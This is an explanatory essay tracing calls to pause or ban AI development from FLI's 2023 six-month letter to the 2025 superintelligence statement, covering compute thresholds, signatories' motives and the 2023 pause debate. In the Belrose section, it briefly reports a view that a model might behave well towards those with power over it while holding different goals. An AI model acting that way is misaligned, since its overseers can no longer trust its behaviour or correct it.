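# From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence: how calls to restrain AI changed, 2023 to 2025

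## What a demand to restrain AI has to specify

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and public figures have asked companies and governments to stop, delay or forbid parts of the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known requests came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023, FLI asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In October 2025, it called for a prohibition with no end date in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Other groups have published their own demands.

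These demands are hard to compare because people use the same few words for quite different proposals. In September 2023 a group of writers who all thought AI dangerous held an online debate about pausing it. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and found that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, a participant, thought afterwards that many opponents had argued against something other than what supporters had in mind.

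### Models and training runs

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers feed the model huge amounts of data, and a program, rather than a person, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. A training run is this process from the first adjustment to the last.

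Pre-training, the main stage of building a model, takes weeks or months for the largest models and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, and build a product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window and web access. A demand has to specify whether it would halt training, release or both, because halting only training would leave existing products on sale, while halting only release would let companies keep training in private.

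A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

### Training compute as a measure of power

People usually predict how powerful a model will be from its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would take about 53,000 of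 these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Compute tracks a model's power because of scaling laws. When developers use more compute in training, the model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way, and models with smaller errors tend to be able to do more. Compute is also a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

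This lets campaigners or lawmakers set a numerical threshold above which a restriction applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. A United States executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) takes a similar approach to the letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", suggesting that a pause could, for example, cover training runs above some amount of computation.

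A compute threshold has weaknesses, and most of them get worse the longer a restriction lasts. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The largest training runs are also growing about fourfold a year on Heim and Koessler's figures, or tenfold in roughly twenty months, so a threshold that covers only frontier models one year will cover many ordinary ones a few years later. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy.

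Some improvements to a model add little or nothing to its training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although the fine-tuning involved usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training when they wrote. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers have since made large improvements by letting models work for longer on each question, which uses compute after training is over.

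Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues similarly that compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, so a compute figure should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. This suggests that regulators could reasonably use compute to decide which projects must stop in a halt, but that it is a poor guide to when those projects may start again.

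### GPT-4, AGI and superintelligence

GPT-4 is a particular model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability, and people disagree about where either begins.

In its 2023 FAQ, the Future of Life Institute described AGI as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". In the 2025 statement it described superintelligence, a higher level of capability, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

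Small changes in wording can greatly change which systems count as superintelligence. The statement's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. (The copy on FLI's website is dated March 2026, though FLI launched the statement in October 2025.) A system that beats everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and is mediocre at the rest would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the statement.

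To enforce the pause, an inspector could compare a planned training run with GPT-4's, given the figures for both. No superintelligence exists for comparison, so whoever enforced a ban would have to judge beforehand whether a project was likely to produce one.

### The five things to settle

Any demand for restraint has to specify what to restrain, when the restraint starts, how long it lasts, what ends it, and who must act. In medicine, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it.

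A rule against selling a new drug still lets the company study it in the laboratory, test it on volunteers under supervision, and keep selling its older products. Someone who wants to restrain AI likewise has to name an activity (training, release or use) and a threshold. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute stated that it wanted to pause only training above the level of GPT-4, not AI development in general.

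A demand to restrain AI has to specify when the restraint begins. Some people want an immediate halt, while others want a conditional pause, which begins only when a model shows a specified danger or a safeguard is missing. Drugs are restrained in both ways. A new drug is restricted from the outset, whereas a recall stops sales of a drug already in pharmacies only when reports of harm come in. A conditional pause depends on someone running the right tests and on developers agreeing in advance which results would trigger it.

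A fixed-term pause halts some AI development for a stated period. It is like a six-month driving ban, which ends on a known date whether or not the driver has improved. An open-ended prohibition has no end date and is more like a company's wait to sell a new drug. Nobody can tell the company how long it will wait, and a drug that keeps failing its trials may never go on sale.

The wait ends when the lifting condition is met, which for the drug means trial results good enough to satisfy the regulator. This requires both evidence and somebody with the authority to judge it. It is easy to write a demand that includes the first and forgets the second. A demand to wait "until it is safe" leaves open who decides whether it is.

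A demand also has to specify who must act. With drugs, the company has to apply, the regulator has to rule, and customs officers have to stop unapproved imports, since otherwise the rule would mostly benefit foreign sellers. With AI, the demand could apply to a single laboratory, all the leading laboratories, one government, or several governments together. The choice can reverse someone's view of a proposal. In *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, Mati thought that a six-month halt by a few laboratories acting alone would probably have done harm, but wanted humanity to get better at coordinating such halts. Alexander's blog later published a comic dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement between the United States and China while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone.

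A demand to restrain AI also has to specify how it would be enforced. According to Alexander, the 2023 debaters shared at least a rough idea of enforcement, in which governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

The five answers also constrain one another. FLI argued in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which made it easier to ask a handful of companies to stop without waiting for a treaty. That argument doesn't apply to a halt with no end date. The length of a halt also affects the threshold. Alexander points out that training methods and computers keep improving, so one day a laptop might be enough to train a model that now needs a data centre. A compute threshold would have to keep falling to cover models with the same ability.

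### Pause, moratorium, prohibition, licensing

A pause is a temporary halt that may be voluntary, and the people who stop expect to resume. A moratorium is a more formal halt, usually declared by a government or a professional body. FLI used the words in roughly this way in its 2023 letter, when it called on laboratories to pause and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

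A prohibition, or ban, forbids an activity to every developer until it is lifted, although it can include a condition for lifting it. Under licensing, a regulator decides each application separately, and a developer must satisfy the regulator that a system is safe before building or releasing it. Drug approval is a form of licensing.

Real cases can involve several of these at once. FLI's favourite precedent in 2023 was recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together genetic material from different sources. Researchers halted experiments with it because of possible hazards. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, they prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for safely continuing other work.

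Campaigners and journalists often mix up "pause", "moratorium", "ban" and "prohibition". Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), moves from "pause" to "de facto ban" to "lengthy moratorium" within two paragraphs. The sharing kit for the 2025 statement, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, uses both "prohibition" and "ban". One of its suggested posts is about banning the "reckless" development of superintelligence, which suggests that careful development might be acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said in Hardin's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

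Journalists can change the substance of a demand as well as its label. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by reporting that the signatories want a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". They had asked for a prohibition on developing it, which would take effect years earlier. The five answers are a safer guide to any of these demands than the noun in the headline.

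### The organisations

- FLI, founded in 2014, organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI; the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it.
- PauseAI is a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023.
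- ControlAI is a campaign group based in London that lobbies politicians for binding limits on superintelligence.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco whose open letter of 2023 acknowledged a risk of human extinction from AI; it meant the letter to establish a consensus about risk, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* explains.

### The main demands by date

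- March 2023: FLI asks all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- March 2023: Yudkowsky, in the magazine *TIME*, asks for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.
- May 2023: PauseAI forms, and seeks a halt to training the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely.
- September 2023: An anonymous laboratory researcher makes the case for conditional pauses.
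- September 2023: FLI calls for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*.
- October 2023: FLI and the youth group Encode Justice publish a joint letter on AI licensing in the United States.
- October 2024: ControlAI publishes *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence.
- October 2025: FLI asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
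- November 2025: MIRI researchers publish a draft international agreement to postpone superintelligence.
- March 2026: A coalition that FLI convened includes a prohibition on superintelligence in its Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- September 2026: Alex Sobel in the British Parliament, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the US Congress, introduce bills to ban superintelligence.

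## The six-month letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the press began covering it on 29 March. FLI's staff wrote the letter and, according to the FAQ FLI published on 31 March, consulted AI experts, including Stuart Russell and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories only found out about the letter when FLI asked them to sign it, so a signature is fairly weak evidence of what somebody thought about any particular clause, such as the one about six months.

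FLI puts the number of signatures at more than 30,000, a figure its executive director repeated on the letter's first anniversary (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March. A PDF of the letter that FLI made on 5 May lists 27,565, fewer than FLI had announced five weeks earlier, and two MIT students writing in June put the number above 50,000. FLI's trouble checking names may explain some of these differences. Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI meant to publish it, and others then added people who had never signed.

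The best-known signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who headed the smaller AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Nobody who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic appears among the prominent names that FLI listed, although those companies were the most likely to have to stop.

### What FLI asked the laboratories to do

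In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and not to resume "for at least 6 months".

The words "at least" make six months a minimum, so an eight-year pause would also satisfy the sentence. But descriptions of the request soon omitted those words. Fortune called it a six-month moratorium, and then FLI, in its FAQ nine days after the letter, described it as a pause "for 6 months".

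The threshold shifted in a similar way. FLI wrote "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter and "larger than GPT-4" at the start of the FAQ. Further down the FAQ, it suggested training compute as the practical measure but gave no figure. A figure would have been hard to give because OpenAI had withheld details of GPT-4, which FLI's newsletter of the same day described as a departure from normal practice (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). Any other laboratory would have had to estimate the threshold before it could tell whether a planned training run crossed it.

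FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. To verify it, outsiders would have needed to know who had enough chips for a training run of GPT-4's size and what they were using them for. But FLI listed tracking large pools of computing power among the measures that developers and policymakers still had to work out, so the pause would have had to begin before the main way of verifying it existed. Verification may still have been possible, because so few companies could train at that scale. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the largest computing centres use megawatts of power and are detectable from space.

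The pause also had to include "all key actors", which FLI did not name but described in its FAQ as a very small pool. FLI wanted all of them included because it believed that the companies themselves would like a pause but might feel unable to stop while their rivals carried on. It believed that a public commitment by every laboratory would remove this pressure.

If the laboratories did not agree to pause, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It did not specify how long the laboratories should have to agree, which governments should act, or whether the moratorium should also last six months.

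FLI presented its request as one OpenAI had already half accepted. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to have independent reviews before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew. FLI quoted this and replied, "That point is now." But FLI was asking developers to stop growth beyond GPT-4 during the pause, not just slow it as OpenAI had described.

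### What the six months were for

FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols, which were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

This is a demanding standard, similar to the one criminal courts require for a conviction. FLI claimed ample legal precedent for it, but its example was a principle from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker requirement, since a car can occasionally crash without posing an unreasonable risk. FLI also wrote in the letter that the latest models could not be understood, predicted or reliably controlled by anyone, including their creators. If so, six months was probably too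 short to prove that more powerful models were safe.

In parallel, FLI wanted developers to help policymakers to speed up work on governance. Its list was long:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic and of tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
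- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) advised policymakers on what they could do immediately. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists its seven recommendations, which largely match the letter. The first two are compulsory third-party audits and the regulation of access to computing power. None of the seven headings covers institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, probably the largest item in the letter. Even without that item, several recommendations, such as a national AI agency and new liability rules, would normally need legislation.

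Much of the industry's ordinary work could have continued during the pause. FLI exempted the use of systems already on the market and wanted developers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 and improving it.

### A pause shorter than the work

In the FAQ, FLI wrote that it mainly hoped the companies racing each other would stop during the six months and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It said the governance measures involved many parties and would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but that the letter and the proposed pause could help create the political will for them. As an early sign, it cited UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, which had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics.

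On a generous reading, this concession does little to weaken FLI's position. The laboratories and experts would write the protocols during the six months, but the governance work would only have to begin, so no regulator would need to be working by September. The letter's wording allows this reading, because FLI told laboratories to use the pause for the protocols and placed the governance work alongside it.

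FLI's newsletter, published the same day as the FAQ, doesn't fit the generous reading. In it, Akhil wrote that FLI thought some of the governance measures should be in place before laboratories trained even larger models, and then listed nearly everything in the letter. If the measures have to come first and will take longer than six months, the pause has to last longer too.

The letter contains a condition with no date. FLI wrote in bold that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This confidence should be stronger for systems with greater potential effects. Taken alone, this is close to a condition for lifting an open-ended prohibition, except that FLI didn't say who "we" were or who would judge whether the confidence was justified.

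The six-month minimum and the condition with no date are compatible if the pause continues until there is enough confidence to resume. But FLI did not specify what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

This omission made the letter easier to sign. Someone who thought it would be many years before any protocol could make such systems safe could read "at least" as allowing a pause of any length, while someone else could sign expecting training to resume in the autumn. Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, signed it, although MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky was asking for an indefinite halt that month.

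The omission also carried a risk for the more cautious signatories. If the laboratories had agreed on some protocols by September and declared them good enough, a signatory who objected that adequate protocols were impossible would have found it awkward to explain signing a letter that asked for them within six months.

FLI could have avoided much of this by asking for a longer pause, such as two years. Neither the letter nor the FAQ contains a calculation behind the six months, but FLI had a reason to keep the figure low because it argued that other countries could not catch up in that time. A longer pause would have weakened that argument, while a shorter one would have left less time for governance. FLI also argued that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may prove uncontrollable. That argument would apply just as well to a ten-year pause, but it mostly persuades people who already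 think the next systems could be that dangerous.

### The precedents

FLI's main precedent for a pause was the halt to recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference. FLI credited the conference with leading to huge progress in biotechnology, and suggested that stepping back can speed up later progress by building trust between scientists and society.

This supports the idea that researchers can stop, work out safeguards and carry on, but not the choice of six months. FLI did not mention how long the halt had lasted, and by its account the experiments resumed once the conference had produced rules for them. FLI was also describing scientists who halted their own experiments, whereas the AI pause depended on companies that FLI itself thought were locked in a race.

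In a footnote to the letter, FLI gave other examples of technologies on which society had "hit pause": human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make a virus more dangerous) and eugenics. Several of these, including eugenics, are closer to an open-ended prohibition than to the six-month pause for writing protocols that FLI proposed.

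### What Tegmark said he expected

The six months ran out in September 2023 without a pause. Tegmark then told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate one. He thought many people had been anxious about AI but afraid to say so in case they were called "Luddite scaremongers". His key goal was to legitimise the worry so that people would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He considered the letter an overwhelming success by that standard, citing US Senate hearings and politicians who now felt comfortable asking questions. He gave The Guardian (2023) much the same account of his expectations and blamed a "race to the bottom" for the companies' failure to stop.

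Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that FLI had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

Some earlier evidence supports Tegmark's account, although he had an obvious reason to say he was aiming at something else once the campaign had missed its stated aim. The March newsletter contains a short piece about the physicists who petitioned in 1945 against using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. At the end, Akhil asked readers how likely it was that AI laboratories, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, would pause their research. Within days of the letter's launch, FLI evidently had doubts that they would.

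Tegmark's claim is also narrow, since he said only that he had not expected an *immediate* pause. In the same interview, he said he wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. Companies would have to wait until they had shown that a system was safe, and he thought that this would itself pause some of their work. That pause would last as long as it took to prove safety, rather than a fixed number of months.

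All this makes it hard to read six months as an estimate of how long the protocols would take to write. If FLI had expected the laboratories to comply, it would have needed to make such an estimate and work out who would declare the protocols finished. To start a public argument, it needed a figure that was easy to remember and modest enough that a wide range of people would sign the letter.

FLI probably meant "at least 6 months" as a real minimum. People often ask sincerely for things they don't expect to get, and FLI relied on the number when it argued that other countries couldn't catch up in six months. FLI would have been glad to see a six-month pause, but it probably didn't think that was all the time the world needed, so it had no six-month plan to abandon when the term ran out.

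### Why experts signed

MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), for a course, and it had not been peer-reviewed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, mostly in April and May 2023.

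Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. "More than a few" doubted it was realistic or even the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe any signatory expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most respondents did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter and were more worried about problems such as misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

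A few respondents liked the idea of a short break. One, who was anonymous, struggled to think of any point in history when a "six-month cool-down" would not have improved how people adopted a technology. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought it would be wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe.

The respondents all believed companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped the letter would get somebody's attention. Reiner thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, unlike a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

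These answers suggest that people could support the letter without expecting a pause. They are better evidence of this than Tegmark's recollection, because the respondents gave them months before the deadline and had no campaign to defend. But they come from only 37 of more than 30,000 signatories, and Struckman and Kupiec call their sample exceptionally small and biased. They looked for the earliest signatories, many of whom FLI had approached personally. People who signed later, after reading about the letter in the news, may have been keener on the pause itself.

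Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire included questions about whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen, but not about how long it should last, so the study can't show how many signatories would have preferred three months, or ten years, to six months.

The interviews at least show how much the signatories disagreed. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but he wanted the power to inspect the data and methods behind new models. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), wanted strong regulation of industry but not of research. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had worked at OpenAI, would have been more comfortable if AI development happened only in research. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop at all, and that even a 1% chance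 of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build them.

Koppel described the letter as an attempt to get as many people as possible to agree on some common ground. A pause of at least six months was short enough for Perilli to sign and, because it had no upper limit, long enough for Koppel, although neither seems to have thought six months was the right length.

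## Objections to a fixed six months, and the alternatives of 2023

People with very different views could sign FLI's request for a six-month pause, but by the time the six months ended, few people would defend it.

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to work out how to do the most good, hosted the September 2023 debate about pausing AI. According to the dates in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, most of the main posts appeared between 16 and 25 September, and FLI's six months ended on the 22nd. Many of the debaters had signed the letter, but Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* that the organisers couldn't find one person to argue for a simple six-month pause. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that "nobody really supported", and said the people who signed it each wanted one of the positions it lay between.

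A few of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did like the idea of a short break. But the debaters had thought about pauses more than most signatories had, and their objections to a six-month pause conflicted. Some wanted a far longer halt, some wanted it later, and some wanted none.

### Yudkowsky's case that six months was far too short

Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, the day the press began covering the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the letter's signatories. But he did not sign it, because he thought FLI was understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it".

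He noted that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023. He thought making a superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could easily take half as long. Those 30 years would be sixty times the six-month minimum FLI had called for. The time it took to build AI is weak evidence of how long it will take to make it safe, but he also expected progress to be slow because engineers normally learn from their failures, and he thought the first serious failure with a superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He added that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, which would make it hard to wait and stop at the last safe moment.

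Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would:

- shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI
- track every GPU sold
- cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved
- be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement

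He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. After many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Yudkowsky's essay sets no clear condition for lifting the moratorium. He thought that surviving superhuman AI would take preparation and new scientific insights, but he didn't specify how much would be enough or who would decide. His institute, MIRI, later worked on such details.

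FLI could easily answer the objection that six months was too short, because it had asked for "at least" that long. Yudkowsky agreed that the pause would be an improvement, so on this point he and FLI mainly disagreed about tactics. He thought that people who had just heard about the danger, and whose first thought was that perhaps nobody should build such a thing, deserved to hear how much it would take to prevent it.

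The more serious reply concerns the danger of what he wanted instead. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter wrote that the plan made sense for somebody who put the chance of doom above 99%. The commenter put it below 20%, and wrote that for somebody with that view, threatening to bomb Chinese data centres was "absolutely insane". Another commenter noted that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third answered that these cases were no guide to what China would do, because in both a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

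It is also unclear whether any halt could last as long as Yudkowsky wanted. Alexander tested this with an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI by about 2040. The strictest limits on computing power he could enter delayed it only to 2070. That delay of about 30 years is roughly the minimum Yudkowsky thought necessary, though the estimate is only as reliable as the tool's assumptions.

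Alexander also considered the risks of doing without AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would end in catastrophe or steep decline within a century at over 50%, mostly because of engineered diseases and political decay. These are guesses, and he wrote that the lower figure for AI didn't oblige him to favour racing ahead. He liked short, carefully designed pauses.

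Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry to Yudkowsky's, that a short pause might turn into a long one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he listed moratoriums that ended, including the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, and others that became bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty. Barnett meant the list as a warning, but the fact that governments sometimes extend moratoriums also gives people who want a long halt a reason to support a short one.

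### A length and a threshold tied to no safety milestone

At an MIT event in April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) noted that this was one of his few public responses to the letter.

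He objected more to where FLI had drawn the line than to how long the pause would last. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, the laboratory that had prompted the letter had no training run to pause. Alexander reports that most people in the debate also expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run, which would have made the pause useless.

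Altman had an obvious interest in finding fault with the letter, but people without that interest made the same complaint in more detail. Alexander asked when a pause should happen if it could last only six months. Researchers who study how to control AI work better with more advanced models to experiment on, so the most useful time to pause would probably be just before somebody builds a dangerous one. The right length would then depend on how far behind rivals were. If Western laboratories were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the laboratories could pause for just under two years and stay ahead.

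Alexander called this a "surgical pause". Its weakness is that nobody knows how close dangerous AI is or how far behind the rivals are. Its supporters answered that one should guess cautiously at both, which is reasonable advice but doesn't set a date for the pause.

FLI's best reply is that in March 2023 there was no safety milestone to tie the pause to. The laboratories were supposed to write the safety standards during the pause, so FLI couldn't make the length of the pause depend on those standards.

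There is also a decent argument for drawing the line at GPT-4 from Holden Karnofsky, who was not defending the letter. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better ways of using an existing model, would produce models that could cause a catastrophe. If nobody can tell where the danger begins, the best models already in use are a sensible place to stop, because people have at least some experience of them. In hindsight the line was probably too cautious, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2023. Companies have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Karnofsky feared.

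But this argument supports only the threshold. If laboratories should stop because they can't tell whether the next model is dangerous, they should start again when they can tell, and there was no particular reason to expect that by 22 September.

### Belrose's case that a rush would follow

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought that a pause would make AI more dangerous. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) is mainly about alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend.

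She argued that alignment research depends on trying things out on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause, researchers could only use models at GPT-4's level or below, which she thought developers could already align quite well. She pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in her view, worked on theories that mostly turned out to be useless or misleading.

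She then argued that sudden jumps in ability are much more dangerous than steady progress. When each model is only a little better than the last, developers can use well-tested older models to help check the new one. After a big jump, the new model may be too capable for the old ones to check, and developers have less time to fix problems.

She thought a pause would produce such a jump because most proposals covered training but not chip development. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Once the pause ended, developers could use all of this improvement, known as the compute overhang, at once. Governments could reduce the overhang by lifting the pause gradually, but she expected that countries outside the pause would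 be catching up by then and that political pressure to lift it quickly would be intense.

Her opponents disputed nearly every step. Karnofsky thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount by studying existing models, whereas she thought they had little left to learn about alignment from GPT-4. Daniel Filan objected to her history, and argued that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, written long before GPT-3, had got some important things right. Others thought that GPT-4's good behaviour was poor evidence of alignment, because a model could behave well towards people who had power over it while having quite different goals. Alexander thought this last dispute ended unresolved.

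The part of the overhang argument about chips depends on what the pause covers. Karnofsky's ideal pause would stop companies from building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and Yudkowsky wanted the big clusters shut down. Either measure would shrink the overhang. Belrose had already argued that governments would find chips much harder to restrict because they have so many other uses. She is probably right, and FLI did not ask for hardware restrictions in its letter.

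David Manheim disagreed with her about treaties. She thought governments would never agree on a worldwide pause, and that enforcing one would risk a permanent global tyranny. He cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, along with several arms treaties. He argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has led to global tyranny. Alexander sided with Manheim on tyranny, which he thought was a far less likely outcome than a treaty failing because countries refused to sign it or because it didn't work.

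In the comments under Belrose's essay, one defence of a pause was that it would be a stop-gap until stronger international regulation was ready. Belrose answered that calling it a stop-gap did not mean the regulation would follow, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if it didn't. The same question applied to FLI's proposal, since FLI hoped that six months would create the political will for measures it knew would take longer.

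### How much a six-month pause would have delayed

Belrose was writing mostly about pauses that last for years. By a rough calculation, the overhang after six months is much smaller.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) in six months. Heim and Koessler's fourfold figure would give a factor of 2. The table below sets the largest training run at the start of the pause to 1 and shows how large the largest runs would be later.

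| Months since the pause began | No pause | Pause, no catching up | Pause, full catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1 | 1, then 2.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 18 | 11.2 | 5 | 11.2 |

If the laboratories don't catch up, they resume at the usual pace from where they stopped and reach every later level six months late. If they catch up fully, they go straight to 2.2 when the pause ends, so the pause has kept everyone at the old level for six months but hasn't delayed anything due afterwards. If they make up half of the lost growth, they jump by a factor of about 1.5 and stay three months behind.

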